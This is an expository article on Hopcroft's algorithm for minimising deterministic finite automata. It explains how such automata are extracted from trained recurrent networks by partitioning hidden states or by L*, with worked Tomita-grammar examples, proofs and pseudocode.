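# Hopcroft's algorithm for minimising finite automata, and its use on automata extracted from neural networks

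## Finite automata, recurrent networks and equivalent states

Hopcroft's algorithm takes a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it, and returns the smallest DFA that accepts exactly the same strings. John Hopcroft published it in 1971. For a fixed alphabet, its running time grows no faster than n log n, where n is the number of states in the original DFA. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2011), in *Minimization of automata*, call it the most efficient algorithm known for the general case.

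Programs for text processing and computational linguistics have long relied on minimisation of this kind. Since about 1990, researchers have also tried to replace trained recurrent networks, which are neural networks that read sequences, with DFAs that behave the same way. The extracted DFA usually contains many equivalent states, which Hopcroft's algorithm merges. Merging them doesn't change which strings the DFA accepts, so any mistakes in the DFA remain.

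### Deterministic finite automata

A DFA has five parts: a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, a transition function δ, a start state, and a set F of accepting states. For every state q and symbol a, δ gives exactly one next state, δ(q, a). To process a string, the machine begins in the start state and applies δ once per symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A DFA's language is the set of strings it accepts. A set of strings is a regular language if it is the language of some DFA.

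Take the strings of 0s and 1s that nowhere contain 000. To decide whether a string belongs, a machine needs to track only how many zeros stand at the end of what it has read so far, and four states are enough:

| State | Zeros at the end so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | none | q1 | q0 | accept |
| q1 | one | q2 | q0 | accept |
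| q2 | two | q3 | q0 | accept |
| q3 | 000 has occurred | q3 | q3 | reject |

On the string 1001 the machine stays in q0, moves to q1 and q2, and returns to q0, so it accepts. On 10001 it reaches q3 at the third zero and never leaves, so it rejects. A rejecting state with no way out is called a trap state. Some authors leave it out and treat a missing arrow as rejection, so the reported size of the same machine can differ by one between papers.

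A DFA has a fixed number of states, so it cannot recognise a language that requires unlimited counting. The standard example is the language of balanced brackets, which is not regular because a DFA would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets.

### The Tomita grammars

The language of strings without 000 is the fourth of seven that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. These languages have become the usual test set for extracting DFAs from networks, partly because the correct DFA for each is known. The state counts below are for the smallest DFA, including any trap state.

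| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s: 1* | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10: (10)* | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly absent: 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 |

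Two versions of the third grammar are in circulation. The wording in the table comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and constrains only the 0s that come directly after an odd run of 1s. The regular expression in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) is stricter, requiring every later run of 0s to be even once an odd run of 1s has occurred. The string 100110 satisfies the table's wording but doesn't match the regular expression. Anyone comparing an extracted machine with the third Tomita grammar therefore needs to know which version the network was trained on.

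The grammars also differ in the share of strings they accept. Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, so a network that rejected everything would misclassify only one of the 32,768 strings of length 15. Grammars 5 and 6 accept and reject much closer to equal numbers of strings, and Wang and colleagues found that networks took much longer to learn them.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a string symbol by symbol. In place of a state from a finite list, it carries a vector of numbers from each symbol to the next, and this vector is its hidden state. If h_t is the hidden state after t symbols and x_t is the t-th symbol, then

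h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t),

starting from a fixed vector h_0. A second function f takes the hidden state at the end of the string and returns accept or reject. In the simplest design, the Elman network, g(h, x) = tanh(Uh + Vx). Here U and V are matrices of weights that training adjusts, x stands for a vector that represents the symbol, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) use more elaborate versions of g. In the experiments of Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, the hidden state had 100 numbers.

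A network small enough to work out by hand shows how close the two kinds of machine are. Let it have three units, u, v and w, each either 0 or 1, and all 0 at the start. Let z be 1 when the current symbol is 0, and 0 when the symbol is 1. At each step:

- the new u is 1 if z ≥ 1;
- the new v is 1 if (old u) + z ≥ 2;
- the new w is 1 if 2 × (old w) + (old v) + z ≥ 2.

The network accepts if w is 0 at the end. Unit u is on when the last symbol was a zero, v when the last two were, and w from the moment 000 has occurred, so the network recognises the fourth Tomita grammar. Starting from (0,0,0), it can reach six hidden states:

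| Hidden state (u,v,w) | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (0,0,0) | accept |
| (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (0,0,0) | accept |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | (0,0,0) | accept |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (0,0,1) | reject |
| (0,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (0,0,1) | reject |
| (1,0,1) | (1,1,1) | (0,0,1) | reject |

This table is a DFA. It has six states when four would be enough, because u and v keep tracking the latest symbols after w has determined whether the string is accepted.

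### Why a trained network can behave like a DFA

A recurrent network resembles a DFA in that its next hidden state depends only on the current one and the current symbol. Weiss and colleagues accordingly describe it as a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine". Because a practical network has trained weights and real-valued units, two different strings will rarely produce exactly the same hidden state.

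On a real computer, a recurrent network has only finitely many hidden states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that if the hidden state has D numbers of k bits each, a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states can represent the network. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs, and finite-precision networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, are exactly as powerful as DFAs. These results guarantee that a DFA exists but don't help find one that a person could use. A hidden state of 100 numbers of 32 bits each gives up to 2^3200 states, a number with 964 digits.

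Small DFAs are plausible because hidden states bunch together. When the weights of an Elman network are large, tanh pushes every unit close to −1 or 1, so the hidden state is near one of a finite number of corners, much as in the three-unit example. Merrill and Tsilivis base their extraction method on this effect, which they call saturation, and cite evidence that trained networks approach it. Training can also pull hidden states together directly. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained networks on short strings to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. During training, the hidden states of different strings merged until finitely many remained, and at that point the error fell on strings of every length they tried, up to 10,000 symbols. Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly models a regular language must organise its hidden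 states to correspond with the target DFA, a result that Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) cite as part of their motivation in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A trained network is not guaranteed to be robust in that sense.

A DFA extracted from an LSTM may only approximate it, because LSTMs can count, which takes more than a fixed number of states. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 random regular languages and tried to predict the state of the smallest DFA from each hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs grew. It rose when they treated a few DFA states as one, which suggests that the networks often did not clearly separate states that the language distinguishes.

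Kolen objected in 1994 that hidden states which start close together may drift apart exponentially, so that any grouping of them produces a machine that looks nondeterministic. Wang and colleagues tested part of this objection by training ten networks per Tomita grammar from random starting vectors. With enough groups, the starting vector made little difference to the extracted DFA. This is reassuring for the seven small Tomita languages, but it does not settle the question for larger ones.

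Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, resemble finite automata less closely than recurrent networks do, because they do not pass a single fixed-size vector from symbol to symbol. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some languages the smallest DFA is doubly exponential in the size of a transformer that recognises them.

### What a DFA offers that the network does not

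A reader can understand the four-state table for the fourth Tomita grammar in a minute. An Elman network with 100 hidden units has 10,000 numbers in the matrix U alone, and inspecting them doesn't reveal the rule against 000. A DFA also takes little compute to run, which is why Ginn and colleagues extract finite-state transducers (automata that write an output string as they read) for uses such as mobile keyboards.

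The larger advantage of a DFA is that it permits exhaustive checks. There are about 10^60 binary strings of length 200, so Wang and colleagues tested their networks on samples of 100,000. The four-state machine needs no sampling. Reading three zeros leads from each of its states to q3, and both arrows out of q3 return to it, so the machine rejects every string containing 000, whatever its length. An algorithm can also decide whether two DFAs accept the same strings. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide the corresponding question for recurrent networks computing with unlimited precision.

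Extraction can expose errors that ordinary testing misses. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses until it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their extraction procedure, which compares candidate DFAs with the network, found that the network accepted "25.net", a string with no @ sign. It found this error even though it never produced a DFA that represented the network well. A property proved about an extracted DFA holds for the network only to the extent that the two agree.

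### Equivalent states and distinguishing strings

The six-state machine from the hand-built network accepts the same strings as the four-state machine, so some of its states are surplus. To identify them, let L_q be the set of strings that a machine accepts when it starts from state q. Two states p and q are equivalent if L_p = L_q. Otherwise, some string belongs to exactly one of these sets, and any such string is a distinguishing string for the pair.

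In the six-state machine, (1,1,1) and (0,0,1) are equivalent. Both are reached only after 000 has occurred, and no continuation leads to acceptance from either. The states (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) are not equivalent, although both are accepting. The string 0 distinguishes them. It leads from (1,0,0) to (1,1,0), which accepts, and from (1,1,0) to (1,1,1), which rejects. No single symbol distinguishes (0,0,0) from (1,0,0), but the string 00 does.

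Whether two states are equivalent depends only on which further inputs the machine would accept from each, not on how it reached them or which numbers the network held there. Reading the same symbol takes equivalent states to equivalent states, so they can be merged safely. Merging (1,1,1), (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) turns the six-state machine into the four-state one.

The same notion applies to the merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed during training. In their model, two hidden states can merge only if the training data contain no distinguishing string for them, meaning that the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment agreed on every future output. But many pairs that could have merged never did, so a trained network can solve its task perfectly and still hold redundant states.

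Every regular language has one smallest DFA, unique up to the names of its states. In this DFA, every state can be reached by some string and no two states are equivalent. The four-state machine is the smallest for its language, since the empty string separates q3 from the other three states, the string 0 separates q2 from q0 and q1, and 00 separates q0 from q1. If the DFAs extracted from two networks accept the same language, minimisation turns both into the same machine, even if the networks differ in size, architecture and every weight. A reader can confirm this by matching up the states. Nondeterministic automata may have several next states for the same symbol, and Berstel and colleagues point out that the smallest one for a language is not always unique.

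Many networks produce more than an accept-or-reject answer. The corresponding automaton is the Moore machine, which assigns an output to every state and emits one output after each symbol. A DFA is the special case with two outputs, 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest, as *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) describes. Equivalence is defined as for DFAs, but with outputs in place of acceptance, so two states of a Moore machine are equivalent if every continuation gives the same outputs from both.

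First, extraction groups a trained network's hidden states and records how symbols lead from group to group. An exact minimiser such as Hopcroft's algorithm then merges the equivalent states of the extracted machine. If the result is still too large, or contains states that exist only because of errors, a further reduction can simplify it at the risk of changing which strings it accepts. The last step is to compare the final machine with the network.

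## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

To turn a trained recurrent network into a DFA, a researcher has to choose the states, the start state, the transitions and the accepting states. The alphabet is already given. Partition methods group the network's hidden states and use each group as a DFA state. Query methods build the DFA by testing which chosen strings the network accepts. Minimisation typically removes many states from a DFA extracted by a partition method, but few or none from one built by a query method.

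### Dividing the space of hidden states

Partition methods rely on the tendency of hidden states to cluster. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with four hidden units to accept only strings without 000 and plotted the hidden states from a small test set, which fell into clusters. In networks that classified unseen strings well, the clusters tended to be clearly separated. They took this as a sign that groups of clusters correspond to the states of a DFA.

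The simplest way to separate the clusters is to lay a grid over the space. Each hidden unit in these early networks took a value between 0 and 1. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut that range into q equal intervals for every unit, so that each hidden state falls into exactly one cell. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to an article by the same group, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). With N hidden units the grid has q^N cells, and the count soon gets out of hand:

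| Hidden units (N) | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 65,536 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

Most cells stay empty, so the procedure doesn't list them. It explores outwards from the network's starting vector by breadth-first search, which handles every string of length 1 before any string of length 2, and so on. The version of Omlin and Giles goes like this:

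1. The cell that contains the starting vector becomes the start state, with that vector as its stored vector.
2. From the stored vector of each state, the network reads each symbol in turn and produces a new vector.
3. If the new vector lies in a cell that the search hasn't met, the cell becomes a new state and keeps this vector as its stored vector.
4. If the cell is already a state, the procedure only draws the arrow and follows that path no further.
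5. A state accepts if its stored vector has a value above 0.5 on the unit that gives the network's verdict.

The search ends when every state has an arrow for every symbol. On the hand-built three-unit network, with q = 2, it starts in (0,0,0) and finds (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,0,1) and (1,0,1), in that order. The result is the six-state machine in the earlier table. The search never reaches the remaining two cells, (0,1,0) and (0,1,1).

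Different values of q give different machines, so researchers need a way to choose one. Omlin and Giles looked for the smallest q whose machine classified the whole training set correctly. Giles and colleagues extracted machines from several networks at several values of q, minimised them, and picked the small machine that appeared most often. They tested this method on strings from a random 10-state DFA that they had deliberately not looked at. They extracted the same 10-state machine from a network with ten hidden units at q = 2 and from a network with six hidden units at q = 2, 3 and 4, and it matched the original DFA. The machines at other values of q were all different and usually very large.

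The trained networks in that experiment each misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%. The extracted DFA misclassified none, so it was more accurate than the network it came from, and its fidelity to that network was below 100%.

The grid method didn't scale to larger networks. Weiss and colleagues tried it with q = 2, which gave even their smallest network a grid of 2^50 cells, and no extraction finished within the 1,000-second limit. The partial automata often had over 60,000 states, and hardly any string of length 1,000 could run through them without hitting a missing transition. On the strings that did get through, agreement with the network was often above 99%. Weiss and colleagues point out that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grid that fine may give nearly every hidden state its own cell.

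In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn drew a histogram of each unit's values and divided the unit's range halfway between neighbouring peaks. A simpler variant grouped two hidden states together if every unit's values agreed to within a threshold. This variant recovered correct machines, but the threshold needed tuning for each network, with 0.1 working for one and 0.00001 for another.

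Most later work uses k-means. The user picks a number K, and the algorithm places K centres among the recorded hidden states. It assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This gives K clusters regardless of the number of hidden units, which avoids the rapid growth shown in the table above. Ginn and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms and found no clear benefit. The user still has to guess K. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, extracted five machines of increasing size from every network, minimised them, and kept the one that did best on a validation set.

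### Filling in the arrows and the verdicts

Breadth-first search works with clusters as well as with cells, but it needs one run of the network for every pair of state and symbol. With a large alphabet, sampling takes less computation. The procedure runs the network on a set of strings and fills the transition table by recording the cluster before each step, the symbol read, and the cluster after.

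A sample may miss some combinations of cluster and symbol, which leaves gaps in the table. Ginn and colleagues had this problem with transducers that turn spellings into pronunciations. A transducer produces no output for a string that needs a missing arrow, although the network does. They therefore also ran the network on artificial words, which were all the strings of up to six symbols that they could assemble from short letter sequences in the training words. If the inputs are vectors of real numbers, no table can list them all. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles this case by extracting lattice automata, which resemble DFAs but can read an infinite alphabet.

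The start state is the cluster that contains the network's starting vector. Dave and colleagues decided by majority vote which clusters accept. Watrous and Kuhn marked a state as accepting if the network's output was at least 0.9, as rejecting if it was at most 0.1, and as uncertain in between. When a state received two different marks, they split it by moving or adding cuts. One of their machines for the first Tomita grammar was correct except for one state wrongly labelled as accepting. The network it came from had correctly classified only 67% of the strings of up to ten symbols.

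### Why one state becomes several clusters

Some of the surplus states come from the network itself, like the three rejecting hidden states in the hand-built example. Trained networks also have redundant states. Van Rossem and Saxe counted every distinct hidden state as a separate state, without clustering. Their parity network, trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, still ended with far more than the two states that parity requires.

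Their theory offers a reason. Agreement on all later outputs is not enough for two hidden states to merge. The following must also hold:

C < N × G^(n−m).

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings that lead to the hidden states, n is the length of the shortest continuation in the data, and N is the number of continuations. G measures how much the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Small initial weights make G less than 1, so the right-hand side grows with m. Pairs reached by long strings therefore merge, while pairs reached by short strings may never do so. The measurements fit this pattern, with hardly any mergers below a certain string length. Many pairs above that length also failed to merge, possibly because they never came close enough during training for the effect to operate.

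The partition adds more copies. The grid lines are fixed regardless of where the bunches lie. At q = 2, two hidden states that differ on only one unit, with values of 0.49 and 0.51, fall in different cells, and a bunch that straddles the line on three units can spread over eight cells. K-means always returns K clusters, so if there are fewer than K bunches, it splits some of them or forms clusters from a few stray points. Researchers accept this because too many clusters do less harm than too few.

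### Conflicting transitions

With too few clusters, hidden states that should be separate are grouped together, and the same symbol then leads from one cluster to two different clusters. The network is still deterministic, and the ambiguity arises only because clustering discards the differences between the grouped states. Kolen's objection to extraction concerns machines that look nondeterministic for this sort of reason.

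Wang and colleagues settle such conflicts with a rule from Schellhammer and colleagues (1998). Let n(c, a, d) be the number of recorded steps in which the network read symbol a in cluster c and moved to cluster d. For each c and a, the extracted machine keeps only the arrow to the d with the largest count.

This is harmless if, say, the hidden states in one cluster go on the symbol 1 to two clusters that stand for the same DFA state, since either arrow classifies strings correctly. When the two targets stand for different DFA states, the rule produces a wrong transition, and a single wrong transition can ruin the machine. For example, suppose the language is all strings without 000, and one cluster, M, holds the hidden states after one zero and those after two consecutive zeros. On another 0, the hidden states after one zero stay in M, and those after two move to the rejecting cluster. In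 random strings, the network is one zero into a run about twice as often as it is two zeros in. The arrow from M back to M therefore has the largest count, and the rule drops the arrow to the rejecting cluster, so the resulting machine accepts every string.

Breadth-first search makes the same mistake without any counting. The first hidden state to reach M comes from the string 0, and its successor after another 0 is again in M. The search follows only that stored vector, so it does not detect the conflict. Omlin and Giles acknowledge that the search order can change the extracted machine, though they found that minimisation usually makes the differences insignificant.

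More careful procedures treat a conflict as evidence that the partition is wrong. Watrous and Kuhn moved or removed cuts so that the two conflicting targets became one state, then started again. If no set of cuts removed all the conflicts, they concluded that the network might have no finite-state interpretation. Ginn and colleagues instead split the source cluster when two targets for the same symbol both exceed a minimum count, using a simple classifier trained to separate the hidden states that lead to each target. The split may create new conflicts in the clusters that lead into it, so they check those again. They discard targets below the minimum count. Finally, they remove states that no string can reach and minimise the rest with Hopcroft's algorithm.

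The minimum count matters because real data are noisy. If every stray observation could split a cluster, the clusters would soon be reduced to single hidden states, and the automaton would overfit the sample.

### Learning a DFA from questions

Query methods descend from the L* algorithm, which Angluin introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed complete DFA recognises the language and, if it doesn't, supplies a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

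L* keeps its answers in a table. The rows carry strings that lead to states, the columns carry strings that might tell states apart, and each entry records whether the language contains the row's string followed by the column's string. Two row strings with identical rows count as the same state for the time being. The algorithm may propose a DFA only once the table meets two conditions:

- It is closed: whenever a row string is extended by one symbol, the resulting row already appears among the states. If it doesn't, the extended string becomes a new state.
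- It is consistent: if two row strings have the same row, they still have the same row after any one further symbol. If they don't, the algorithm adds a column that exposes the difference.

For the language without 000, the table begins with only the empty string as row and column. The empty string belongs to the language, and so do 0 and 1, so L* proposes a machine with a single accepting state. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows. Now the empty string and 00 have the same row, but one further 0 leads to acceptance from the former and to rejection from the latter. This calls for the column 0. The same check then finds a difference between the empty string and 0, which calls for the column 00. The finished table looks like this, with 1 for membership:

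| Row string | then nothing | then 0 | then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extensions 1, 01 and 001 have the same row as the empty string, and 0000 and 0001 have the same row as 000. Reading the transitions from these rows gives the four-state machine after one counterexample.

The columns are the same distinguishing strings that separated the four states earlier. Any two states of a DFA that L* proposes differ in some column, and that column's string is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Every state is also reachable, since its row string leads to it. A DFA that meets these two conditions is the smallest for its language, so a minimiser has no states to remove.

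The argument depends on Angluin's way of adding columns. The pseudocode that Weiss and colleagues give adds only one suffix of each counterexample as a column, so a proposed automaton can temporarily contain equivalent states. After the counterexample 000, the single new column 00 yields a proposal with two accepting states, which are equivalent because the automaton accepts every string. Once a proposal has the right language, its states are all distinguishable again. Running a minimiser is therefore a precaution that takes little computation when a time limit stops the algorithm early.

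### The network as teacher

Weiss and colleagues use a trained network as the teacher. The procedure can easily answer a membership query by running the string through the network and recording whether the network accepts it. Equivalence queries are hard because a DFA and a network may differ on a string that nobody has tried. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a recurrent language model with rectified linear units matches a given weighted or probabilistic automaton. Restricting the comparison to finitely many strings makes the question decidable but still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

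Weiss and colleagues replace the exact equivalence test with an approximate one. It compares L*'s proposed automaton with a coarse automaton built by partitioning the network's hidden states. The partition starts as a single cell covering the whole space, and a breadth-first search explores both automata in parallel.

The network's verdict on a string may differ from the proposal's. That string is a counterexample and goes back to L*.

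Alternatively, two strings w1 and w2 may reach the same cell but different states of the proposal. The next step requires a string s that distinguishes the two states. Weiss and colleagues assume that every proposal is minimal, which guarantees that such a string exists. The procedure runs w1 followed by s, and w2 followed by s, through the network. If the network and the proposal classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they agree on both, the network treats the two hidden states differently, so the cell is too coarse. The procedure then splits the cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with a wide margin, and restarts the search.

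Each division after the first adds one cell, so the crude machine grows slowly. The first division cuts along the ten units on which the hidden states differ most, producing up to 1,024 cells, because a very coarse machine would match a very small proposal too easily. The user also supplies one accepted and one rejected string at the start, to keep L* from settling on a one-state automaton.

Every counterexample found this way is real, because the procedure has checked it against the network. If the search ends without finding a disagreement, the procedure accepts the proposed automaton as correct, but the network may still differ from it on some input.

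### How well the extracted machines match

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network with two layers of 100 units on each of the seven Tomita grammars, and recovered the correct DFA from every network in under two seconds. They then tested random 10-state DFAs over three letters, using layers of 50, 100 or 500 units and limiting extraction to 30 seconds. Fidelity was at least 99.8% at every string length they sampled, up to 1,000 symbols. Eight of the nine extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. In a wider set of experiments on 54 random languages, which also used LSTMs, extraction ended with exactly the target language 36 times. In one case it stopped far too soon and produced a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

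The language of balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z was a harder test, because no DFA can recognise it. After 400 seconds the extracted machines agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled brackets nested up to eight deep. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their equivalence test with random sampling, agreement fell to 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM, and the machines handled depths of only two and three. Nearly all random strings over that alphabet are unbalanced, so sampling rarely finds an informative one.

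K-means did even worse on these networks. With up to 100 clusters, it produced automata that roughly tracked bracket nesting to depth three but accepted some unbalanced strings. For the LSTM trained on email addresses, it produced an automaton that rejected every string.

L* also failed on the email network. After 178 seconds it proposed a DFA with 134 states, and the next refinement ran out of time. This DFA did little better than random guessing on the training strings, all of which the network had classified correctly. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small DFA to represent. Minimising the DFA would not fix this, because a DFA can be the smallest for its own language and still match the network very poorly.

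Dave and colleagues judged L* less favourably. They trained 3,600 networks on the Tomita grammars and four bracket languages, and extracted 18,000 DFAs by clustering and 3,600 by L*. For well-trained Tomita networks, the two approaches were about equally accurate, but the sizes of the L* machines varied widely between training runs. For the fifth grammar, whose smallest DFA has four states, the largest L* machine had more than 200 states, while clustering mostly produced machines with fewer than ten. The methods differed more on networks trained to only about 85% accuracy. L* failed to extract a valid DFA from these LSTM and GRU networks on the third and seventh grammars, while clustering remained fairly stable.

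Differences between the two studies may explain their conflicting results. Weiss and colleagues kept only networks that scored at least 99.9% on a development set, which suits L* because it treats each answer as final. Half-trained networks make errors, and L* builds states to reproduce them. Clustering averages over many hidden states and discards rare transitions, which removes some of the errors but also some of the network's real behaviour. Dave and colleagues also gave clustering an advantage by choosing each machine from five candidates by validation score, while L* produced only one. The approaches disagree most on the bracket languages, where the two studies used different networks, alphabets and numbers of clusters. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

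### An extracted machine with eight clusters

Minimisation therefore matters mainly for machines extracted by partitioning. As a constructed example, suppose a network is trained on the language of strings without 000, and k-means with K = 8 gives the machine below after the most-frequent rule has resolved all conflicts. Cluster 1 is the start state.

| Cluster | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
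|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 3 | 2 | accept |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | accept |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | accept |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | accept |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | accept |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | reject |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | reject |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | accept |

On 1001 the machine moves from cluster 1 to 2, 4, 5 and back to 1, and accepts. On 10001 it moves to 2, 4, 5 and 6, stays in 6 on the last symbol, and rejects. Once it enters cluster 6 it can reach only clusters 6 and 7, both of which reject.

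No arrow leads to cluster 8, although the network did pass through it, since k-means forms clusters only from recorded hidden states. For example, hidden states in cluster 5 might have moved on the symbol 1 to cluster 1 on 41 occasions and to cluster 8 on three. The rule would then have kept the arrow to cluster 1 and dropped the only arrow into cluster 8. Cluster 8's own arrows are based on those few visits, and the one on 1 wrongly leads to a rejecting cluster. Adding a 1 to a string without 000 cannot produce 000, so the string should still be accepted. The error has no effect because no string reaches cluster 8 in the automaton. The other seven clusters accept exactly the strings without 000, with three more states than the language needs.

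## Hopcroft's algorithm step by step

The eight-cluster machine accepts exactly the strings without 000, but four states are enough. Two operations reduce it to four. The first removes every state that no string reaches, so it cannot change which strings the machine accepts. The second merges equivalent states, which requires a proof that the accepted strings stay the same.

### Why merging is safe

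[q] denotes the set of all states equivalent to q, including q itself. The merged machine has one state for each of these sets, and its start state is the set that contains the old start state. The symbol a leads from [q] to [δ(q, a)]. A set is accepting if its members are accepting.

The definition works because the states in a set agree on whether they accept and on which set their arrow for each letter leads to. Two equivalent states p and q have L_p = L_q, so the empty string belongs to both sets or to neither, and p and q are either both accepting or both non-accepting. For any letter a, a string w leads to acceptance from δ(p, a) exactly when aw leads to acceptance from p, and the same holds for q. Since p and q accept the same strings, δ(p, a) and δ(q, a) do as well, so they lie in the same set. Berstel and colleagues call this equivalence the Nerode congruence and describe minimisation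 as the problem of computing it.

The merged machine accepts the same language as the old one. On any string, the old machine starts in state q and the merged one in the matching state [q], and each symbol takes them to another matching pair. They therefore end in matching states, so both accept the string or both reject it.

The merged machine is also the smallest possible DFA for its language. Suppose it has m states, all reachable, and let u_i be a string that leads to state i. For the four-state machine, these strings could be the empty string, 0, 00 and 000. Any two different states i and j have a distinguishing string s, so exactly one of u_i s and u_j s belongs to the language. If another DFA for the same language reached the same state on u_i and u_j, it would accept both u_i s and u_j s or reject both. The other DFA must therefore reach a different state on each of the m strings,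 so it has at least m states.

If the other DFA has exactly m states, it is the same machine with its states renamed. Pair the state it reaches on u_i with state i of the merged machine. Suppose that a leads from state i to state j in the merged machine, and that u_i a ends in the state paired with k in the other DFA. If j and k differed, there would be a string s for which the merged machine accepts exactly one of u_j s and u_k s. But the merged machine accepts u_i a s exactly when it accepts u_j s, and the other DFA accepts u_i a s exactly when it accepts u_k s. Since the two machines accept the same language, they must accept both u_j s and u_k s or reject both, which contradicts the choice of s. So j = k, and all the arrows match. Minimisation can therefore test whether two DFAs accept the same language. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking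 and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes this method and one other.

### Separating instead of merging

The definition of equivalence compares sets of strings that are usually infinite, so it doesn't give a method for finding equivalent states. One method is to find two states with the same verdict and the same next state for every input symbol, merge them, and repeat. Berstel and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which work well on machines without cycles, such as those that store dictionaries.

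Merging clusters with identical rows fails on the eight-cluster machine. The symbol 0 leads from cluster 6 to cluster 7 and from 7 to 6, so their rows would become identical only after the two were merged. No two of the seven reachable clusters have identical rows, so the method merges none of them, although the machine has three more states than it needs.

Hopcroft's algorithm begins with the accepting states in one block and the rejecting states in another. It treats states in the same block as equivalent until a splitter separates them. A splitter (B, a) is a block B paired with a symbol a. It splits a block C if a leads from some states of C into B and from others to states outside B. These two groups of states become two new blocks.

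The algorithm never separates two equivalent states. At the start, any two states in different blocks have a distinguishing string, because the empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones. Each cut preserves this property. If the symbol a leads from p into B and from q to a state outside B, the two targets lie in different blocks, so some string s distinguishes them. The string a followed by s then distinguishes p from q.

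Once no splitter cuts any block, the algorithm has also separated every pair of inequivalent states. Two states in the same block then move to a common block on each symbol, and so on along any string, so the automaton either accepts the string from both states or rejects it from both. The final blocks are therefore exactly the sets of equivalent states.

These two facts hold for any order of work. The speed comes from the choice of splitters, which is the contribution of Hopcroft (1971), in *An n log n Algorithm for Minimizing States in a Finite Automaton*. In short pseudocode, the algorithm runs as follows:

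```
remove every state that no string reaches
blocks  := the accepting states, the rejecting states
waiting := (the smaller of these two blocks, a) for every symbol a

while waiting is not empty:
    take any splitter (B, a) out of waiting
    X := all states from which a leads into B
    for each block C with some states in X and some outside X:
        C1 := the states of C in X
        C2 := the states of C outside X
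        replace C by C1 and C2 in blocks
        for every symbol b:
            if (C, b) is in waiting:
                replace it by (C1, b) and (C2, b)
            else:
                add (the smaller of C1 and C2, b) to waiting

return blocks
```

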